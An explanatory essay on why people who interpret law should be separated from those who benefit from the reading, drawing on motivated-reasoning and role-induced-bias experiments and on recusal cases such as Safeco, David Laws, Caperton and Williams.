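# Separating the legal interpreter from the party who benefits from the interpretation

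## The problem of a sincere interpreter with a stake in the answer

Separating the legal interpreter from the beneficiary means arranging a legal decision so that whoever decides what a rule means does not benefit from the answer, or at least cannot decide it alone. The most familiar example is a judge who steps aside from a case because she owns shares in one of the parties. The practice guards against corruption and also against people's more ordinary tendency to find a reading of the law convincing when they gain from it.

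The American insurer Safeco is an example. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on the use of credit reports, requires an insurer to notify a customer when it takes an "adverse action" based on a credit report, which for insurance includes an "increase in any charge". Safeco used credit reports to set the first premium it offered new customers, and it sent them no notices. According to Thomas (2007), in *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr*, Safeco's position was that an initial rate could not be an increase. The word "increase" does suggest an earlier, lower figure, and a new customer has paid Safeco nothing before.

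The Supreme Court disagreed. A first premium can be an increase, as the Ninth Circuit's *Spano v. Safeco Insurance* (2008) restates the holding. The proper comparison is with the rate the customer would have received had the insurer ignored the credit score. According to Claims Journal (2007), Safeco had mistakenly thought that the law did not apply to initial applications. The Court never had to decide whether everyone at the company sincerely believed this, but it is easy to see how they could have, because the reading was respectable and spared the company from sending many letters telling people that their credit history had cost them money.

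### Interpreter, beneficiary and stake

An interested interpreter is a person, office or AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps rather than only answering questions) that decides what the law means when it, or someone it serves, gains from one answer. The beneficiary is the party who gains if a particular reading prevails. The stake is the gain, or the avoided loss, that depends on the answer. The interpreter and beneficiary may be the same person, but often they are not, as when a compliance lawyer reads a statute for her employer. Her own stake is then indirect, and consists of her fee, her promotion or her wish to be useful to colleagues.

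A stake need not be financial either. David Laws, a British member of Parliament, claimed expenses for rent paid to the man he lived with, although from 2006 the rules forbade members to rent from a partner. He maintained that he had not regarded his landlord as a "partner" as the rules used the word. New Statesman (2011) quotes John Lyon, the parliamentary commissioner for standards, who accepted that Laws mainly wanted to keep his sexuality private and who had no evidence of a "conscious breach of the rules".

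This case is less clear than Safeco's. Laws had given his landlord £99,000 towards the purchase of a London property that the two shared, and the committee that examined his conduct thought that such contributions should have left him in no doubt about the word "partner". It also found that his rental agreements were misleading and designed to conceal the relationship. So he is a poor example of innocent error, even if he believed his own account of the word. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 16th May 2011* (2011), Kevin Barron, who spoke for the committee, singled out Laws's failure to seek advice, which had made him "judge and jury in his own case".

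### How a wanted reading becomes a believed one

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments, gives the standard psychological account. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find support for it.

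The bias enters during the search for evidence. A person who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and may construct a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Everything she recalls may be true, but she does not notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she would have consulted another part and could have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, called the result an "illusion of objectivity". In sincere motivated reasoning, a person's reasoning is biased towards the conclusion she wants, but she believes she is being fair.

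Reason still limits the effect of a stake, because on Kunda's account people will often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong enough. How far a stake can sway a reader therefore depends on how many presentable justifications are available, and doubtful law offers many. A lawyer may properly argue from a statute's words, purpose or drafting history, or from earlier decisions, and these often point in different directions. Without using a disreputable method, someone who hoped to send no notices could rely on the ordinary sense of "increase" alone, while someone who hoped to receive one could begin with the reason for having notices at all.

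Ethical Systems' *Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a practical guide for organisations, therefore advises making rules clear enough that nobody can define the same act in two ways. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* offers some experimental support for limiting interpreters' discretion. It reports two preregistered studies of how sympathy for a litigant affects the reading of a statute, with participants who included 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy swayed participants less when they were told to follow the text's plain meaning than when they were told to follow the legislature's intent. Sympathy is not the same as a stake in the outcome, but it draws on the same ambiguity. However, Safeco could also appeal to plain meaning, so fixing the method in advance helps only if the interested interpreter does not choose it.

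A simpler remedy would be to tell the interpreter to be careful. Kunda reviewed much evidence that people who expect to justify their judgments to others think harder and show less of several common biases. But the subjects in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, so we cannot infer how much this expectation would reduce bias in someone with a stake. It also improved judgment only when people learned they would have to explain themselves before they saw the material, and had no effect when they learned afterwards. In several other studies, incentives or exhortations to be accurate failed to remove the bias.

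Researchers have also long disputed whether motive causes this kind of error. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that prior belief could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. They argued that people reached the flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs made it seem more likely. An insurance lawyer who has spent twenty years among insurers may find the insurer's reading natural without wanting any particular outcome. The distinction matters less for designing institutions than for psychology, since the error comes with the position on either account. It does matter when choosing a replacement interpreter, because a retired insurance lawyer no longer has a stake but may still hold all the same beliefs.

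### The argument for separation

The case for taking the decision away from the interested interpreter, or for putting a check on it, runs as follows.

1. Law is often open to more than one reasonable reading.
2. A stake in the answer shifts an interpreter's reading towards the beneficiary.
3. The interpreter cannot see the shift.
4. Penalties for bad faith therefore do not reach it, because there is no bad faith to find.
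5. So the decision, or a check on it, should go to someone without the stake.

The first premise needs little defence, although some rules are clear and the argument does not apply to them. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, for which the evidence is mixed. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, an experimental article on professional judgment, gave statutory interpretation problems to judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public. The answers of the public and, to a slightly lesser degree, those of 284 law students varied with their cultural values. The answers of the judges and of 217 lawyers did not. This suggests that legal training and experience protect against at least one kind of bias.

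It is unclear how far that protection extends. The experiment tested loyalty to a cultural group using problems on paper, and none of the judges stood to gain from an answer. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* reports that judges could show polarization in their writing when they make high-stakes decisions in court. Neither result shows what a lawyer does with a doubtful statute when her client's money depends on it. Experiments that assign people to one side of a dispute and then ask for their honest estimate of the case are closer to the lawyer's situation, and they test the second and third premises together.

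American law tests the fourth fairly directly. Safeco's customers sought the heightened damages that the credit-reporting statute reserves for willful violations, and the Supreme Court agreed with them that "willfully" covers reckless disregard of the law as well as deliberate breach. But it held that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading was wrong but not objectively unreasonable, according to the study guide LSD.Law's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr*. In 2023 the Court applied a different test under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Under that test, according to a note by the law firm WSGR on *Schutte v. SuperValu*, fault depends on whether the defendant actually believed its interpretation when it submitted the claim. A company that privately doubted its reading can no longer defend itself with a clever argument it found later.

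A sincere motivated reasoner is likely to pass both the test of whether his reading was reasonable and the test of whether he believed it. He does believe it, and Kunda's account predicts that he will have built a presentable justification before believing it.

One could instead penalise a wrong reading regardless of what the reader believed. The House of Commons did roughly this when it suspended Laws for seven sitting days. The committee's report, quoted in UK Parliament's *Commons debate on Standards and Privileges report on David Laws* (2011), found serious breaches "whatever his motives". Such a penalty applies to sincere readers too, but it comes late and only if somebody notices the breach. Laws's breaches went back years before his living arrangements came to public attention. Before it is imposed, the penalty works only as an incentive to be accurate, which may not be enough for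 a reader who cannot see what is wrong with his reasoning.

The conclusion also assumes that a reader without the stake exists and that this reader will do better. The first assumption is harder to defend wherever the beneficiary also controls the official interpretation. The record of judges who step aside, independent lawyers, compulsory second opinions and assigned opponents provides evidence about the second. For AI systems, the second and third premises need new evidence, because a theory about human wishes may not apply to them. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, by Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, for example, examines how an assigned legal role affects language models' summaries of judicial decisions.

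### No one may judge their own cause

Lawyers held that no one may be judge in their own cause long before psychologists produced findings that support the rule. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, traces the maxim to Roman law, where a principal text is an imperial decree of 376, and credits the English jurist Edward Coke with turning the notion into a phrase. Scott (1932), in *The Enactments of Justinian*, dates the decree to 378 and translates it as forbidding anyone to judge a case of their own or to "interpret the law for himself". The ban on interpreting has had less attention than the ban on judging, although it fits a company reading a statute better than any rule about judges does.

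The maxim rests on more than bias. Thomas Hobbes, whom Yale quotes, presumed that people act for their own benefit, but he added that even a perfectly fit man should not arbitrate his own cause. His reason was that equity allows each party an equal benefit, so if one may be judge then so may the other, and the quarrel continues. That argument would hold even if the second premise failed. It applies most clearly where two parties are in open dispute, and less clearly where an official reads a rule at her desk and nobody on the other side knows that a question has come up. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, among others, contests how far the maxim holds even for judges.

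### Four devices

Legal systems have four main ways of acting on the argument.

- Recusal is the withdrawal or removal of a decision-maker who has a stake in the decision; in the law reporters' glossary entry ICLR's *Nemo iudex in causa sua*, the judge steps aside and the case goes to a different judge.
- Independent counsel is a lawyer whose appointment, pay and removal do not depend on the beneficiary (in the United States the term also names a special prosecutor, which is a different office).
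- A second-opinion requirement is a rule that an action may not go ahead, or earns no legal protection, until another qualified reader has agreed.
- Adversarial review is review in which someone has the task of arguing against the proposed reading before a third party decides.

Two questions tell them apart.

| Device | Does the interested interpreter keep the decision? | Does anyone argue the other side? |
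|---|---|---|
| Recusal | No, a replacement takes it | Not because of the recusal |
| Independent counsel | Usually, with counsel's advice | No, counsel gives their own best reading |
| Second-opinion requirement | Only in part, since acting alone is barred or unprotected | No, the second reader agrees or declines |
| Adversarial review | No, a third party takes it | Yes, by assignment |

Applying each device to Safeco's question shows how they differ. Recusal fits badly because a judge can hand a case to a colleague, but an insurer cannot hand over the conduct of its business, and someone there has to decide whether the next customer receives a letter. An independent lawyer could have told the company that a first premium may count as an increase, but the company could have ignored her advice. A second-opinion requirement would have made it harder for the company to proceed regardless, although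 a second reader who also began with the ordinary sense of "increase" might well have agreed with the first. Only adversarial review would have given someone the job of making the customers' argument, and it would have needed a third person, with no interest in the premiums, to hear it.

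## What taking a side does to legal judgment

An insurer's lawyer may read the word "increase" in her employer's favour because she works for an insurer, or she may work for an insurer because she already saw the law that way. Watching lawyers at work cannot show which explanation is right. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 481 American lawyers who expected their cases to go to trial within six to twelve months, according to UCI News. Each lawyer named the minimum result they would count as a win and rated their confidence of getting it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that these forecasts leaned towards the lawyers' own side. But the lawyers had chosen which side to work for, so the survey cannot show that taking a side changed their minds.

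Random assignment avoids this problem. If two groups read the same file and chance alone decides which side each group takes, a systematic difference between their forecasts must come from the side they were assigned. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to detect this bias, because differing forecasts cannot both be right, but the method does not show whether one group is wrong or both are. Researchers use the term role-induced bias for the shift in a person's real estimate of a case caused by being assigned to one side.

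### Guessing what a judge awarded

The best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), concerned a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. One participant played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They then guessed what a judge given the same papers had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000. After that, they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with notional legal fees of $5,000 each for every five minutes they failed to agree. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

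The experimenters told some people their roles at the start and others only after they had read the papers and made their guesses. Those who found out late showed no self-serving bias and settled more readily, according to a later summary in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). When people knew their side from the start, plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments averaged almost twice the defendants'.

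The timing suggests that the error enters during the reading. According to Autor's slides, the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, and Kunda's account of motivated reasoning gives much the same explanation. Having a reader form a view before she learns who benefits might therefore protect her, but this is difficult in practice because, as Babcock and colleagues recognized, anyone in a real collision knows from the start whether he was on the motorcycle. An employee who reads a statute for her company also knows from the start which answer the company would like.

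The experiment is famous, but it should carry less weight than it often does. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. Their finding about why settlements dropped is more relevant to legal interpretation. The drop came entirely through how participants weighed the legal arguments, because each side gave more weight to those that favoured it.

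### From facts to the meaning of a rule

Predicting a judge's award for a road accident is largely a question of facts and amounts. Deciding what "increase" means is a different task, and lawyers might be better at it. American law schools heavily emphasize how indeterminate legal argument can be, and Spamann points out that this could make lawyers' predictions more accurate on legal questions in particular.

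Two experiments with law students tested whether taking a side changes legal judgment. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied moot court competitions, which are mock appeals, at four American law schools over two years. The students argued whichever side the organisers gave them, and at three of the schools the assignment was effectively random. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought that the legal merits favoured their own side. Their legal writing instructors also judged the more overconfident students to be worse advocates. This is some evidence against the view that lawyers must believe in a case to argue it well, although a correlation cannot settle the question.

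Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks, so they had plenty of time to convince themselves. Spamann gave his students much less time. His participants were 391 students in a course on business organisations at two leading American law schools. They worked in groups of three, in which one student argued for the government, one for the defendant and one played a Supreme Court justice. The case, *U.S. v. Newman*, concerned two portfolio managers who had traded on company secrets passed to them through a chain of people. Under an earlier decision, someone who trades on a tip is criminally liable only if the insider who leaked it received a personal benefit. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of this rule, specifically what counts as a benefit and whether the trader had to know about it.

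In most semesters the students had 15 to 30 minutes to read about 1,200 words, and then argued for ten minutes. Spamann then asked them who would win in the Supreme Court. About 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted a government win, compared with 40% of those who had played justices and about 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The gap between the two groups of advocates was 30 percentage points, give or take 11, and had the same direction in all six semesters. In one semester the students received their roles five days ahead, and they were no more biased than the others. The bias therefore seems to form quickly and then stay about the same size, although Spamann did not assign the preparation time at random.

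So legal training does not remove role-induced bias on a question of law, at least by the second or third year of law school. But Spamann asked students to predict what a court would do, which is not quite the same as asking what they think the law means. Eigen and Listokin's question about the merits comes closer to the second. Spamann's students also argued first and predicted afterwards, whereas a practising lawyer usually advises the client before arguing. And a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. Some readers may well be able to take a side and still judge fairly, but neither experiment shows how to identify them in advance.

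### Experts and auditors

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have more experience than students and a professional duty to be objective. Murrie and colleagues (2013) hired a group of them to score the same offenders' files on standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Only some of the experts shifted, which is consistent with Spamann's point about his students.

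Scoring an offender's risk is a judgment about facts, but it leaves room for discretion, which seems to make bias more likely. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) draws on work by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, who argued that bias can affect even the analysis of fingerprints and toxicology results. Mental health evaluations are often more subjective than these analyses and therefore more exposed to bias.

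Auditors' work is closer to legal interpretation, because they decide whether a company's accounts comply with written standards. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five cases, chosen to have no clear answer under American accounting principles. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company accepted its accounting as compliant 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor.

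The effect was small, and a related difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the manipulation was also slight, since there was no real client. The participants had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Their years of experience made no difference to their answers.

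Simon (2025) argues in *The Adversarial Bias*, a review article, that playing an adversarial role pulls people's views of a case towards that role, including their interpretation of the evidence, beliefs, motivations and emotions. If he is right about the emotions, a lawyer cannot use her sense of fairness to check her reading, because the role will have shifted that too.

### A side without a stake

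The argument for separation is that a stake in the outcome shifts the reading, but Spamann's students gained nothing if the government won. Moore and colleagues tried to separate money from allegiance in a second experiment, with 112 people in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. After advising their principals, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that the principals never saw. The agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

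Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their principal's result, and some could hope for future business from the principal. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain, leaned towards the person they were advising. With only 56 agents, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, moving a company's lawyers from bonuses to fixed salaries is unlikely to make their readings neutral.

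The bias can also outlast the role. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, asked laypeople to sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as interns for either the prosecution or the defence. The bias persisted after participants had given up their roles and no longer had a motive to distort. For this reason, Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". He adds that the mechanism makes little practical difference while a lawyer is working on the case, because her predictions will be wrong either way. It matters more to anyone who hopes that she will lose the bias once she has left the client.

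### The bias blind spot

Moore and colleagues also asked the agents how much their roles had influenced them. The agents' average rating was 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The buyers' agents estimated that the role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

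Many people know that taking a side affects their judgment, but they badly underestimate how much. An interpreter who honestly allows for her bias may therefore correct only a fraction of it.

In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named the wider pattern the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. When the researchers described a series of common biases, people rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about the tendency to do so, and most still stood by their ratings. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others' bias by their behavior but look inward for signs of their own. A biased train of thought feels much like an unbiased one, so they find nothing and conclude that they are fair.

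This makes good faith a poor safeguard. An interpreter who examines her motives will find that she was trying to be fair, and may then trust her reading more. Professional training can make the problem worse. Tess Neal, a psychologist who studies forensic experts, told ASU Now in *Implicit bias* (2016) that psychologists have an ethical duty to account for their own biases. She thought this "probably impossible", but clinicians are taught that they can do it and are invested in believing so.

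### Warnings, rewards and lists of weaknesses

If interpreters could correct themselves with a little help, nobody would need to pay for a second lawyer or another judge. Researchers have tried three kinds of help.

Warnings about the bias have not worked well. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, telling disputants about the bias had no effect on its size or on how often they settled. The disputants expected the other side to show the bias but seemed to think that they themselves were immune, which is an example of the blind spot. Spamann tested a milder reminder. In two of his six semesters, he showed a random half of the students a message before they made their predictions. It told the advocates that he was now asking for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the message and 31 points among those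 who did not see it and had received their roles in class. He found no evidence that the message helped, though the numbers were too small to rule out a useful effect. The message did change the answers, however. Across all roles in those two semesters, 42% of the students who saw it predicted a government win, compared with 24% of those who did not. Spamann suggests that the call for neutrality may have pushed everyone towards even odds.

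Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias either. The participants in the motorcycle case and Moore's agents could all earn money for a good estimate, but the gaps remained. The sums were only a few dollars, so these results do not prove that a large reward would fail. But the agents' bets suggest a reason to doubt that one would work: people who cannot tell when they are wrong do not know what to correct, however large the reward. Moore and colleagues doubt, for the same reason, that the heavier criminal penalties of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress aimed at accounting fraud, would do much about bias that auditors do not know they have.

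The third method, having people list the weaknesses in their own case, worked. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case again with 98 MBA students in 49 pairs. After reading the file, half of the participants had to think about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by an average of $21,783 in the ordinary pairs and $4,676 in the pairs that made lists. Of the ordinary pairs, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of the pairs that made lists, which also spent about half as much on legal fees. The instruction to make a list included a short warning about overconfidence, but warnings had failed on their own, so the list was probably what mattered. People already believe they are being fair, so warning them does little, but writing a list makes them look for evidence they would otherwise have skipped.

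Spamann's result agrees with this work on warnings but doesn't test the lists, because he never asked his students to write one. There is some reason to doubt that lists would have helped them. They had just spent ten minutes across from an opponent whose job was to point out the weaknesses in their case, and they were still biased. But people may give more weight to a weakness they find themselves than to one they hear from an opponent, or perhaps the method works better on facts than on law. Spamann mentions one other success, by Mark Schweizer, who had participants estimate each input to a probability calculation and then showed them the result. Both successes involved non-lawyers and non-legal questions. Short (2024) writes in a master's thesis, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, that the strategies needed to reduce expert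 witnesses' bias in legal settings are unknown.

A written list of weaknesses takes little effort to produce, and a company could reasonably require one before it relies on a doubtful reading. It would be unwise to rely on the list alone, because the interpreter who writes it still has an interest in the reading and decides which weaknesses are serious enough to include.

### Judges who set their politics aside

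The strongest evidence on the other side is *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, by Kahan and colleagues (2016), the experiment in which judges' and lawyers' readings of statutes did not follow their cultural values. Yet the judges, like the public, were divided along cultural lines on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers designed the statutory problems to bring out such divisions by varying who had done the disputed act, so that different readers would sympathise with different defendants. The experiment had working judges interpret statutes, so both its participants and its task are closer to real legal interpretation than those in the motorcycle case.

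The study also weakens the evidence from experiments on law students. Its own law students did nearly as badly as the public, so we would expect students in a moot court to be biased, and their bias shows little about a lawyer with twenty years of practice.

Practitioners' resistance to political bias may extend only partly to a client's interest. Murrie's experts and Moore's auditors had plenty of experience, and their roles still influenced them. Professional norms also treat the two influences differently. The profession tells judges to ignore any sympathy they notice for a litigant's politics, but finding attractive arguments for the client is a large part of a lawyer's work, so she has no reason to think it unusual when her client's argument attracts her.

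People may also learn less about this bias from experience. Babcock and colleagues argue that a litigant could learn about it only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than expected, and even then they might blame the judges. An in-house lawyer gets even less feedback, since most of their interpretations never reach a court.

None of these experiments randomly assigned experienced lawyers to a client and then asked them what a statute meant, so we can only estimate that legal experience probably protects lawyers against some biases and that bias toward a client is probably among the harder ones to resist. The closest evidence on judges with a personal stake comes from real courts, where judges often rule on requests for their own recusal.

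## Recusal of the interested interpreter

Recusal takes a decision away from an interested interpreter and gives it to someone else. A recusal rule must specify what triggers the withdrawal, who decides whether the trigger applies, and who takes over. Legislatures and courts have refined the triggers for two centuries, but in most American courts the judge whose impartiality is in doubt still decides whether to withdraw.

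A recused judge is usually easy to replace. In a trial court, a colleague takes over the case. At the United States Supreme Court, however, no one replaces a recused justice, so the remaining justices decide the case. If they tie, the lower court's ruling stands.

### Listed triggers and open tests

Section 455 of title 28 of the United States Code, the main federal statute on disqualifying judges, lists specific grounds for disqualification and also states a general test that someone must apply. The listed grounds include a financial interest in a party, however small, and earlier work as a lawyer in the same dispute. The general test requires a judge to withdraw whenever her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned".

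The open test replaced a much weaker one. According to Buhai (2011), in *Federal Judicial Disqualification*, the 1948 version of the statute told a judge to withdraw if his connection with a party made it improper, "in his opinion", for him to sit. Congress came to see that this phrase gave the judge almost complete discretion. In the 1970s it rewrote the section so that the test was whether a reasonable outsider would doubt the judge's impartiality.

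English law also combines the two kinds of rule, as Higgins and Levy explain in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*. It presumes bias in any judge with a direct interest in the case. This rule disqualified Lord Hoffmann in litigation over the extradition of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, because he was a director of a company related to Amnesty International, which had joined the case. For less direct connections, English judges use the test from *Porter v Magill*, a 2001 decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. They ask whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased".

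A listed ground for recusal, such as owning shares in a party to the case, takes little judgment to apply because the judge either owns the shares or does not. But no legislature can list every kind of stake in advance. An open test covers unforeseen stakes, but a motivated reader can interpret it as freely as any other vague rule.

Neither kind of trigger does much about a judge's legal convictions. In *Locabail*, a leading case from 2000, the English Court of Appeal said that a judge's earlier employment, earlier judgments and earlier work for or against a party would not ordinarily disqualify her. A judge who used to represent insurers may therefore decide what "increase" means in an insurer's case if she has no remaining tie to the company. Recusal does not remove any role-induced bias that has outlasted her old job.

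### Why courts ask about risk

Don Blankenship was president of Massey, a coal company that owed $50 million after losing a jury trial in West Virginia. While the case was pending, he spent $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's supreme court. According to Buhai, this was more than two-thirds of Benjamin's campaign funds. Benjamin won the election, refused to recuse himself and joined the majority that overturned the award.

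In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the United States Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution required Justice Brent Benjamin of West Virginia's highest court to withdraw from the case. The Court asked whether the circumstances posed too great a risk of bias "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". The majority concluded that they did, because Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had a personal stake in the case and had played a disproportionate part in getting Benjamin elected. The Court did not find that Benjamin was actually biased, nor did it question his statement that he had looked for bias in himself and found none.

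The West Virginia court then reheard the appeal without Benjamin and again threw out the award, because of a contract clause about where the parties could sue. Benjamin's view of the law may therefore have been sound, but a party is entitled to a judge without that stake even if another judge would reach the same answer.

*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) applied similar reasoning to a non-financial stake. As district attorney of Philadelphia in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved his office's request for the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he refused to recuse himself from the same case and joined his colleagues in restoring Williams's death sentence. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who had a significant, personal role in a critical decision in a case may not later judge it, because he might be unable to set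 aside the position he took. The Court considered it irrelevant that Castille's vote had not decided the outcome, because he might have persuaded the other justices.

A test based on the risk of bias suits sincere reasoners because nobody has to prove, or admit, that the judge is unfair. Higgins and Levy point out that in most cases only the judge could know whether she was biased, and if the bias was unconscious, even she would not. A 1911 statute, still in force as section 144 of title 28, shows how a test of actual bias works in practice. It lets a party remove a federal trial judge by swearing to facts that show personal prejudice, after which the judge "shall proceed no further". Buhai reports that such removals are rare. Few judges say anything rash enough to supply the facts.

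A risk test creates uncertainty. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in *Caperton*, called the majority's standard vague and listed forty questions it left open. One was whether courts should take the perspective of a reasonable person, a reasonable lawyer, or a reasonable judge.

### Judges who rule on their own impartiality

Benjamin and Castille each ruled on the request for his own recusal, as is normal in federal courts and most state courts. Vermeule (2012) notes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that higher courts review these rulings deferentially and that nobody reviews the rulings of Supreme Court justices. The code of conduct that the Supreme Court adopted in November 2023 restates the reasonable-observer test but leaves each justice to apply it to himself or herself.

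Letting the judge apply the risk test herself undoes much of what it achieves. She must now decide whether an outsider might think her biased, rather than whether she is, but she does so with the same information and the same wish to be found fair. Antonin Scalia's 2004 opinion declining to step aside from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend, is a good example. Three weeks after the Court agreed to hear the case, Scalia flew on Cheney's government plane to a duck-hunting trip they both attended. He wrote that they were never alone together during the hunt. Buhai replies that an outsider would have known only about the flight and the trip, and would have had to guess at the rest. Scalia knew what had happened, which probably made it harder for him to see how reasonable a suspicious guess would have been.

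In *Refocusing Recusals*, Marbes studied the written opinions of the three West Virginia justices whom the parties in *Caperton* asked to withdraw. One had holidayed on the French Riviera with Blankenship, another had publicly criticised him, and the third was Benjamin. The first two eventually stepped aside. Marbes compares their reasoning with psychological research on the bias blind spot, and argues that Benjamin applied the wrong legal standard by considering whether he was biased rather than whether he appeared to be. She thinks that most judges who refuse to withdraw sincerely, if naively, believe they are impartial. Her reading is plausible, but she began with the theory and applied it to a single notorious dispute, and a cynical judge could have written much the same opinions.

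Buhai's researchers searched two legal databases and found 1,080 federal appeals decided between 1980 and 2007 in which a party complained that a trial judge had refused to step aside. The appeal courts reversed the refusal in 8.1% of them and sent another 3.7% back for reconsideration. For comparison, Buhai cites a study of civil judgments from 1987 to 2000 in which about 12% of plaintiffs' appeals and 33% of defendants' appeals ended in reversal.

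The low rate might mean that judges usually rule correctly on their own recusal. It might also mean that litigants add hopeless complaints about recusal to appeals they are bringing anyway, or that appeal judges defer to the colleague whose conduct they are reviewing. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, reversed in 20% of its 130 cases, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, reversed in 2% of 151. A tenfold gap seems unlikely to come only from differences in how well trial judges ruled, which suggests that deference contributes to the low rate.

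The figures are weak evidence for Buhai's further conclusion that judges find it especially hard to admit that personal feelings affect them. Complaints about a judge's personal relationship with a lawyer succeeded more often than complaints about a relationship with a party (16.2% against 9.4%), but those percentages represent only six and five reversals, and she ran no formal statistical tests. More surprisingly, three of the 26 appeals about shares owned by a judge or a close relative ended in reversal, even though checking a list of shares requires no self-knowledge.

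The survey shows how often appeal courts corrected judges who refused to step aside. Appeal records cannot show how often challenged judges ruled correctly on whether to step aside, because a decision to do so cannot be appealed and courts rarely publish refusals that nobody appealed.

### The observer in the judge's head

English and Australian courts face the same difficulty in a different form, because the judge has to imagine the fair-minded observer. Higgins and Levy liken this to a puppet master asking the puppet for its opinion of him. They compared the leading decisions with psychological research on bias and found that courts credit the observer with a great deal of legal knowledge, including the rules on security for costs and the content of professional codes of conduct. Courts also tend to assume that the more the observer knows, the less she will suspect bias.

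Between the hearing and his judgment in *Taylor v Lawrence* (2002), the judge accepted free legal work on his will from the firm representing one of the parties. The Court of Appeal thought it "unthinkable" that an informed observer would believe this could influence him. It accepted that he had not known the work would be free, but said its view would have been the same if he had.

In Australia, Dyson Heydon was leading a public inquiry into trade union corruption when he agreed to speak at a fundraiser for the Liberal Party, the main rival of the party linked to the unions. He cancelled the speech but stayed on the inquiry, giving 66 pages of reasons. According to Higgins and Levy, he never acknowledged in them that the observer might disagree with him. AUSPUBLAW's *Apprehended bias* (2015) adds that his reasons relied heavily on things lawyers know from associating with other lawyers.

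Higgins and Levy surveyed 1,028 British and 1,036 Australian adults in 2019 for *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*. In one scenario, a judge had accepted free legal services from one side's law firm during the case. Among British respondents, 53% would have disqualified him and 27% would have let him continue, compared with 58% and 23% of Australians. In most of the other scenarios too, the public favoured disqualification more often than courts do, except where a judge merely shared a characteristic such as age or race with a party.

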